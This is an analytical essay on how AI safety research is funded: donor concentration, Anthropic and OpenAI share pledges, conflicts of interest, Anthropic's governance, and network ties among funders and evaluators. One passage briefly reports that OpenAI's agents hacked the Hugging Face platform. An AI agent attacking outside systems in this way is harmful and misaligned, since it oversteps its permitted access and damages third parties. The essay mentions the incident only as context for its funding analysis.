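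The index also depends on whether we count advisers or donors. Counting donors would give about 0.40, assuming that donors other than Good Ventures paid for a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, as they did for its work as a whole, and that none of them was very large. The higher figure, from counting advisers, is better for studying influence on research because the same staff choose the grants regardless of who pays.

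Besides philanthropists, governments pay for AI safety research through AI safety institutes, and frontier companies employ their own safety researchers. Companies do not publish comparable totals, so the rows below are based on assumptions. For governments, $100 million is a round guess; Britain launched its effort in 2023 with £100 million. For companies, a team of 100 people would cost $100 million a year if pay and computing came to $1 million per person.

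| Funders counted for 2025 | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| The four philanthropic funders | 77% | 0.62 |
| Also governments, at $100 million | 63% | 0.45 |
| Also OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at $100 million each | 41% | 0.23 |
| The same, with the companies at $300 million each | 24% | 0.19 |

The index falls by almost two-thirds when governments and companies are included, and then changes little even if the companies spend three times as much. The claim that one couple pays for nearly all AI safety research is therefore probably wrong, though it is close to true of philanthropic funding. Whether to count the companies depends on the question. They give safety researchers somewhere else to work, but they are a poor alternative for a researcher whose findings might embarrass an AI company, and the second row is more relevant in that case.

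Philanthropic funding may become less concentrated in 2026 even as Coefficient Giving grows. The bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, with much less from everyone else. On those estimates, the concentration index would fall to just under 0.4, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is OpenAI stock, is a new donor.

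### For and against a dominant funder

The main defence of concentrated giving is that the alternative was often no money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". In his view, governments move too slowly and their safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, while companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He also thinks philanthropy should back causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor paying customers. Berger is defending his own organisation, but his argument is supported by the fact that very few donors were interested in AI safety for most of the 2010s.

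Another, more general reason to expect few funders is that donors have an incentive to wait. Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, points out that if somebody else pays first, a donor can keep the money for causes that nobody else supports, whereas investors like to be early because they get more of a company for each dollar. When every donor waits, good projects go unfunded. A donor rich enough to fund them alone solves this problem, but may also make the other donors' waiting permanent, since they can reasonably assume that Coefficient Giving will pay.

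The argument against having one dominant funder is that its view can become the field's view. Campos and Schiff cite a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They attribute this partly to rationalism, an online movement that developed around MIRI and values explicit, quantitative reasoning. That culture predates most of the funding, but a dominant funder could still preserve it by selecting researchers who share it.

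An applicant whom Coefficient Giving rejects has few other places to go for a large grant. Resolution's $160 million is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given to everyone since 2019. Coefficient Giving's staff also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans, and they consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think ought to exist. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations, and it thinks many of the best candidates now work at frontier AI companies. This approach probably gets useful work started sooner, but it also means that the staff's opinion of what is missing directly affects what the field becomes. They hedge somewhat by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while the others work on problems that would matter on slower timelines too.

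Funders see some danger in an organisation depending on one source of money. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which an organisation collects only if it also raises money elsewhere. Matching pledges made up almost $10 million of the funding it recommended that year. Longview runs a fund with more than 2,000 individual donors, and when choosing grants it considers whether support from many people would help an organisation show its independence from major funders and industry. Some grantees have also raised money from several major funders. The research institute FAR.AI names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

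Having several funders helps less if they all rely on the same people to evaluate grants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform on which any large donor can join a round, choose which evaluators to trust and split the cost of shared favourites in proportion to budget. For the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz was to provide about $5 million. Two of the seven evaluators Habryka listed for that round, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, had also been recommenders for Tallinn's fund in 2025.

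## How donations came to depend on AI share prices

The fortunes that first paid for AI safety research came mostly from other businesses, such as Facebook and Skype. The largest recent promises are in shares of the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, its employees and its founders have set aside or pledged stock worth about $260 billion at the closing price on November 23, 2026, and a foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Nobody knows yet how much of this will go to AI safety, but even 1% of the Anthropic stock would be more than twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

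### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

In early 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake was reportedly worth $500 million at the time, and the Times says it is now worth billions.

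Adjusted for the later share split, Anthropic sold shares at $3.00 in March 2024 and at about $5.61 in March 2025. $500 million was equivalent to 167 million shares at the lower price and 89 million at the higher one. If the nonprofit has kept them all, its stake was worth between $7 billion and $14 billion at the IPO price of $83.

A tax return might give a better answer, but the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders don't know whose return to look for. Good Ventures' own return would show the shares only if Good Ventures received them. The nonprofit's purpose and advisers are also unclear, so the stake can't simply be added to the money available for AI safety.

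### Anthropic's fund, match and pledge

Anthropic stock reaches charity through the company's Public Benefit Fund, employee gifts that the company matches, and the founders' pledge. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, roughly the stock's price early on its first day of trading. Four days later the stock closed at $87.64, and the same shares were worth $144 billion. The estimate leaves out the founders, who hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged 80% of them.

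| Value in billions | At $83 | At $87.64 | At $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 | $74 | $80 |
| Employees' pledges | $20 | $21 | $23 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 | $49 | $53 |
| **Total of the above** | **$136** | **$144** | **$156** |
| Founders' pledge | $112 | $118 | $128 |

Excluding the founders' shares, the total is about 1.65 billion shares, so a one-dollar change in the price changes their value by about $1.65 billion, almost five times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Between the first trade, at $111.50, and the close on November 23, these shares lost about $39 billion in value.

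The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share. If the board then added the full 2%, the fund would hold about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would therefore more than double the fund's value, while an ordinary block of shares would gain 50%.

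The fund has no timetable for giving money away and no named recipients. Anthropic has promised more detail about its governance in the coming months. It has suggested large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. It also says its work on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) belongs mostly inside the company, since that work has commercial value too. So the fund, which makes up about half of TechCrunch's estimate, may provide little money for outside safety research.

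**The employee match** has the most direct link to individual donors. About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each one pledged by newer staff, so an early employee who pledges $1 million of stock sends $4 million to charity. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to one. If every pledge gets one of those two rates, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher one. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for the giving.

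Most of these shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after an IPO. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, until about May 17, 2027, though it could end sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring. Even then, the money may take years to reach a working charity, because donor-advised funds have no minimum annual payout.

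**The founders' pledge** is the least certain. Anthropic's IPO filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the amounts, dates and recipients are all undecided. The founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Their lock-up lasts up to a year. It ends on November 18, 2027, or sometime after the third-quarter results if that is earlier, but they can sell some shares after around 180 days. Sataua's figure of nearly $80 billion used the last private share price, in October 2026. Less than a month later the pledge was worth $112 billion, although the founders hadn't promised any more shares.

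Donors can give shares away and keep the votes attached to them. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two contracts in Anthropic's IPO filing under which charities let Dario Amodei vote their Anthropic shares. The charities can't withdraw that permission.

Some of Anthropic's other giving has named recipients. In November 2026 it promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a local charity. We can infer almost nothing from these gifts about how the much larger sums will be spent.

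### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds about 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That valuation looks out of date, since OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was worth $852 billion (Ruwitch, 2026). If the foundation still owns 26%, its stake is worth about $222 billion at the newer valuation, more than the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledge combined.

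The foundation has begun to make grants, but it has spent very little of this wealth on AI safety. The donor directory forecast that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of what its stake is worth. Unlike Anthropic's employees, the foundation is a single organisation, so a few people can decide where all the money goes.

A grantee funded by both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff still isn't well protected against a fall in AI shares. Many of the things that would hurt one company, such as weaker demand for AI or higher borrowing costs, would also hurt the other. Having both funders would give the grantee some protection if one company took customers from the other.

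Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' IPOs would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that if the owners spent a tenth of this each year, as Ransohoff assumed, it would add something like $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends a year, but less than a tenth of what Americans already give, so the new money would change AI safety, a small field, far more than it would change charity as a whole.

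### Why a donor might want AI shares

Most of these donors own AI shares because they founded a company, worked for it or invested early. There is also a case for holding such shares on purpose, as a form of mission-correlated investing, which means choosing investments that do well when a donor's money is most useful. A donor worried about AI might hold AI shares to be richer when AI moves fast and funding for AI safety matters most.

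Let W be the donor's wealth when she gives it away, and m the good that each dollar does. She wants the product of the two to be as high as possible on average, and that average is

E[Wm] = E[W]E[m] + Cov(W, m)

E is the average over possible futures, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if wealth and usefulness tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. An investor who cares only about average returns looks at E[W] and ignores the last term.

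Suppose AI is equally likely to move fast or slowly. The donor can hold AI shares or something steady, such as government bonds, and both are worth 100 on average.

| | AI moves fast | AI moves slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI shares | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Value of steady investment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Good done per dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good done with AI shares | 450 | 50 | 250 |
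| Good done with steady investment | 300 | 100 | 200 |

The AI shares do 25% more good than the steady investment, although they earn no more money on average. The extra 50 is the covariance. The donor should prefer the AI shares even if their average return is somewhat lower. If it were 20% lower, the two investments would do equal good.

If safety money is instead worth 1 when AI moves fast and 3 when it moves slowly, the covariance is −50 and the shares do only 150 units of good. Whether the strategy works therefore depends on when safety money is most useful. People who work on AI safety disagree about this. Fast progress makes the problem more urgent, but research takes time, and a grant to train new researchers may achieve little if powerful AI arrives before they finish. Governments and companies might also spend far more on safety once the danger is obvious, leaving less for philanthropists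 to do.

Share prices are also an imperfect measure of how fast AI is progressing. A serious accident could make safety research much more urgent while new regulation or lawsuits pushed AI shares down, which is the bad case in the example. Anthropic could also fall behind a competitor while AI as a whole advanced quickly. The link can be weak even on an ordinary day. On November 23, 2026, the Nasdaq rose by about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, but Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. A fund that held many AI companies would avoid some of these problems, but an accident could still lower its value when safety research was most urgent.

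Mission-correlated investing also becomes less useful as more donors do it, because a dollar does less good when others are giving more. Suppose that each doubling of the field's money does the same amount of good, and that this amount is three times as large if AI moves fast. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to the need (3 if AI moves fast, 1 if it moves slowly) divided by the field's total money. If everyone else holds steady investments, the total is 100 either way, so the value is 3/100 in the fast future and 1/100 in the slow one. If everyone else holds AI shares, the total is 150 in the fast future and 50 in the slow one, so the value is 3/150 or 1/50, which are both 0.02. The covariance between the value of a dollar and AI share prices is then zero, and one more donor gains nothing from buying AI shares.

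Anthropic's staff and founders hold so much stock that the second situation may be closer to the truth, if many of them fund AI safety. In that case, a donor with no AI shares probably shouldn't buy any for this reason, and might do more good by saving money in case AI shares crash and the new donors give much less.

There is little sign that the main funders have followed this strategy deliberately. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and neither of the reasons Tallinn gives for his investments involves this kind of bet. Investors could also buy AI shares as a hedge without funding a company, since buying Anthropic stock from another investor on the exchange gives Anthropic no money, whereas buying it in the company's funding rounds did.

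### Do donors and grantees come to need high valuations?

Stan (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026) objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports with a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026.

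The example fits the future better than the present. Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, most of whose money so far comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. That fortune isn't fully separate from the AI industry, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI, but the grant did not depend on Anthropic or OpenAI going public. The situation Stan describes would arise if new donors with AI shares replaced Moskovitz and Tuna as the main source of funding, or gave as much as they do.

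At $87.64 a share, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $70 billion. If the donors spent a tenth of that each year and a tenth of the spending went to AI safety, the field would get $700 million a year, about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If the share price then halved, the field would lose $350 million a year, roughly Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitment for 2025. A crash would not reduce the money from shares the donors had already sold.

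Grantees can also become dependent before the new money arrives. An institute that doubles its staff because Coefficient Giving expects many new donors may have to cut jobs if AI shares fall before the lock-ups end. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out that effective altruism is still recovering from the collapse of FTX, whose founder had also promised to give away paper wealth. Anthropic's shares trade publicly and represent a real business, so a repeat of the fraud is unlikely, but an ordinary fall in the price would be enough to hurt grantees. Pollard found, however, that nonprofits weren't counting on an immediate windfall.

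An unstable budget is a practical problem, but critics worry more that grantees will go easy on the companies whose shares pay for their work. The share price by itself gives a grantee little reason to stay quiet, and the attitude of its donors matters much more. Suppose an institute gets $10 million a year from people who hold Anthropic stock, and it publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 1%. If the donors cut their giving in proportion, the institute loses $100,000, but if the finding offends them and they stop giving, it loses all $10 million.

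Donors have a stronger interest in the price. A 1% fall takes about $1.4 billion from the fund, the employees' pledges and the match combined. People who give away their shares no longer profit from them, but they still have a charitable reason to want a high price, because it pays for more malaria nets or safety researchers. The founders also have a personal reason, because the 20% they haven't pledged is worth about $30 billion. A donor who believes that Anthropic's success will pay for a great deal of good may find it hard to judge fairly a proposal that would slow the company down.

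Critics argue that thousands of Anthropic employees could give to similar groups without coordinating, so disagreement among them might do little to limit their influence. Anthropic tends to hire people who already accept its approach to safety. Its employees read the same internal research, have many of the same friends and own the same stock, and they may ask the same few advisers where to give. Each could then sincerely choose groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic continuing to develop AI, such as those that test its models or improve its safety methods. Groups that want AI development to stop would get little, even though nobody had decided to exclude them.

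Berger rejects the idea that his organisation, Coefficient Giving, is an "Anthropic Foundation", and he describes the company's donors as a bunch of individuals whose future giving he can't predict. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the donors have a shared plan, and Berger would presumably know if they had one, since Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. But it doesn't answer the argument that donors can make similar choices without a plan. Berger also has an interest in the answer, because his organisation stands to receive a lot of the money.

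There are better reasons to doubt that the staff will act as a bloc. About half of them don't take part in the matching programme. Some of those who do will care most about poverty or animals, and charities in both areas are already seeking their donations. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influences many technology donors, told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. Giving more to such causes would reduce the employees' influence on AI safety. Others may support critics of their employer, as people in other industries sometimes do. Other foundations and governments could also increase their funding for AI safety, so that no group depended on Anthropic's staff.

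There are hardly any data yet, because most of the shares are still locked up. Once the employees start giving, we could compare organisations that call for binding limits on AI companies with the rest of the field. If the critics are right, the organisations calling for limits should grow more slowly than similar ones even as total funding rises, and the gap should be widest where AI shares supply most of the money. A gap wouldn't prove that financial interest caused it, since Anthropic's employees may honestly think a halt to AI development is a bad idea. But if there were no gap after several years, the worry would look much weaker.

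Moskovitz is the best-known donor whose behaviour we can already observe, and he doesn't fit the critics' prediction. As Anthropic went public, billions of dollars for his chosen nonprofit depended on its share price, yet he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He risked little by saying so, because he has another fortune and no job at the company. An employee whose savings and career both depend on Anthropic would be a stronger test of the prediction.

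A donor who wants to avoid the problem can sell the shares as soon as the lock-up ends and put the money into something unrelated to AI. Grantees could then plan several years ahead, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would no longer threaten their budgets. The donor would give up the benefit of mission-correlated investing, if there is one. In the original example, selling reduces the expected good from 250 to 200. Some donors may think that loss is worth accepting for research that doesn't rely on the success of the companies it examines.

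## Board seats, jobs and family ties between companies and donors

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He has also sat on OpenAI's board, married a co-founder of Anthropic and joined that company himself. His career is the best-documented personal link between the donors and the companies, but it doesn't mean donors run the companies. At Anthropic, seven founders and a trust hold nearly all the formal power, and most investors have none.

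### The OpenAI grant and its board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, for which it received no shares. It wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a "partnership" with OpenAI and less from the money. Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

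OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. According to figures OpenAI later published, the $30 million was almost a quarter of its early donors' total giving to the company.

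Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the companies most worth getting close to. That was a conflict of interest, even though the advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance.

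Outsiders would be less likely to learn of such ties today. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant. Counts of personal ties based on public documents are therefore probably too low, especially after 2017.

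Critics who think the grant sped up AI disagree with its defenders about whether OpenAI needed the money. People also disagree about what the board seat was worth. A few weeks after the announcement, the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* objected to the price. One commenter considered a kinder explanation, that the $30 million was really for a good safety programme that internal politics made hard to fund, but added that Open Philanthropy's published reasoning would then have been a "gross misrepresentation".

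A later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, raised the possibility that OpenAI gave up very little by granting the seat. One participant wrote that young organisations normally offer seats to major backers, and that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join without bargaining. Another responded to doubts about the results, saying it is hard to show what difference any one board member made.

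Open Philanthropy's explanation of its grant to OpenAI lists whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities as a key question for follow-up. A detailed public answer would be better evidence than most of the arguments made since.

The departures from OpenAI suggest that Karnofsky's influence had limits. He was on the board from 2017 to 2021, but the people closest to him at OpenAI left during that time. The Amodeis and several colleagues quit in late 2020, partly because they thought the company was focusing too much on products at the expense of safety. OpenAI might have paid even less attention to safety without Karnofsky, but his seat didn't give Open Philanthropy control. He had been gone for two years when the board briefly removed Altman in 2023.

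### From the funder to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company didn't announce the hire, but *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it the following month. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safeguards policy, first published in 2023. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to Amodei. This reduces the conflict of interest a little, but Kaplan co-founded the company with her.

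The conflict of interest began well before Karnofsky took the job. In 2022 he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, while his wife was president of Anthropic, whose conduct Open Philanthropy's grantees might want to criticise. He has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Open Philanthropy could keep him out of particular grant decisions, but it could not easily remove his interest in what the field thought of his wife's company.

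Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had joined the funder at the beginning of 2019 and later led a team that investigated its main beliefs about AI, summarised early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he was going there to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how the model should think and behave. The job followed naturally from his own reports, which dealt with AI systems that seek power and with systems that pretend to share their developers' goals. Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but wrote that he spoke only for himself.

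Critics usually worry that companies will influence donors through such moves. A grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to offend it. Carlsmith's move shows how donors can also influence companies. Open Philanthropy paid for almost seven years of research on dangerous AI, and then a frontier AI company hired the man who led that research to help shape its main product. Both effects could be real, but two prominent moves are too few to show how common either is. We would need to know where all of the funder's departing staff went, including those who joined universities, governments or groups hostile to the industry.

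### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders wanted to limit the pressure that investors could put on the company. Its first investment documents, in 2021, already included an early version of what is now the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. In Anthropic's IPO filing, the votes are divided like this:

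| Who holds the shares | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | F (one share) | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders and other ordinary holders | A | 49.9% between them on the same matters |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters only |
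| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' share has no economic value, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders would keep their votes even if they gave away 98% of their equity. Their pledge to donate 80% therefore doesn't reduce their control. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days.

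The trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors and give advice, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can also lose its majority on the board when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors shortly before the IPO filing. The trust had filled three of the seven seats and left a fourth empty since May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. With the board split three to three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

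Shareholders can also change the trust without its consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend it. The required majority rises over time. For three years outsiders couldn't tell how strong this protection was. Days before Anthropic filed its S-1, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic then published the trust agreement. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when a good part of the staff agrees with it. It would become much more powerful after most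 of the founders leave.

The trustees used to have closer ties to effective altruism and its donors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names the five whom the company's board chose in 2023:

- Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.
- Zach Robinson, who was running Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed effective altruist projects.
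- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors.
- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, to which Open Philanthropy later gave $2.5 million to spend at his discretion.
- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a global health charity.

Shah, the chair, is the only one of the five who remains. He now serves with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The change weakens the theory that longtermist donors control Anthropic through the trust. It may also disappoint people who hoped specialists in AI risk would run the trust.

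The fifth seat is empty because of another career move. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The ban on owning stock is meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company, but it doesn't stop them from hoping for a well-paid job there. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee because he expected such a job, but a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would remove doubts about whether the prospect of a job had influenced a trustee.

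Current trustees elect new ones for one-year terms, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the company doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee.

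Most investors have little or no say in how Anthropic is governed. Class N holders such as Amazon and Google have essentially no votes. Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Investors used to elect one director, but the structure proposed in the IPO filing would let the trust and the founders together elect the whole board. An early backer such as Jaan Tallinn can't force a decision with his shares, though the founders may still listen to him.

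Amazon and Google have other ways to apply pressure. They sell Anthropic computing power, and Rijo found contracts in the filing that make some of their funding depend on milestones. Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Such targets may give investors influence over a company even if they have no votes. This pressure comes from ordinary commercial partners, not longtermist donors.

### Counting shared organisations

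Researchers who study networks often start with a table of people against organisations, called an affiliation matrix. We write 1 if a person has or had a tie to the organisation and 0 if not. Here is a small one, B, which counts board seats, jobs, advisory roles and shareholdings:

| | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
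| Dario Amodei | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Daniela Amodei | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find how many organisations two people share, we multiply their entries in each column and add up the results. For Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei this gives

1×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2

Doing this for every pair is the same as multiplying B by its transpose, B<sup>T</sup>, which is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The result, BB<sup>T</sup>, is:

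| | Karnofsky | Dario A. | Daniela A. | Carlsmith | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dario A. | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Daniela A. | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlsmith | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tallinn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal shows how many organisations each person has a tie to. Every number off the diagonal is at least 1 because all five people have a tie to Anthropic, so a map of them would have a line between every pair. Without the Anthropic column, five of the ten lines disappear, and Tallinn has no connection to the other four.

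The numbers are also a poor measure of how close people are. Karnofsky has a higher score with Dario Amodei than with his wife, because the table has no entry for marriage. Carlsmith and Dario Amodei both have ties to Open Philanthropy, but Amodei was advising it in 2017 and Carlsmith joined in 2019, so they may never have worked with it at the same time. Tallinn's shareholding in Anthropic and Dario Amodei's job running the company both count as 1.

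No single scale for weighting these ties works well, because the ties do different things. A grant gives the donor some power over the recipient but gives the recipient little over the donor. BB<sup>T</sup> can't show this, because it always gives the same number in both directions. Shares give their owner a reason to want the company to succeed, even if the shares carry no vote. A job gives the employer power over the employee, most of which ends when the employee leaves. In a marriage, each partner usually benefits from the other's wealth, and neither can sell the tie or resign from it to take an impartial role. A better method is to list each kind of tie in its own table, with dates and a record of who could put pressure on whom.

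Long chains of ties need even more caution, because a map can make two people look firmly connected when influence is unlikely to pass between them. Suppose a billionaire funds a charity, the charity funds an institute, and the institute hires a researcher. If each step had a one-in-three chance of passing on the billionaire's preferences, independently of the others, they would have a 1 in 27 chance, or about 4%, of reaching the researcher.

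### Bak-Coleman's map

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a much larger map in November 2026, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Many of them are evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models or review a company's safety claims. The letter said AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) looked up who funds the forum's members and where their staff had worked. He drew one detailed graph, with sources for each connection, and a simpler one that groups the connections into billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators.

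He describes a simple pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to start evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of the evaluator METR, who was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce.

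Bak-Coleman says that the map is "by no means exhaustive", that he used AI extensively to make it, and that readers should tell him about mistakes. He also notes that a few of the forum's members don't fit the pattern. Because he set out to map ties among AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators, the map would tend to leave out an evaluator's ties to universities, governments or unrelated donors. Those ties could make the evaluator less dependent on the group he mapped.

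Former jobs are especially hard to interpret, because people who leave a company may stay loyal to it or become well-informed critics of it. Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI, but in 2025 he was among the former employees who publicly asked state officials to block its restructuring.

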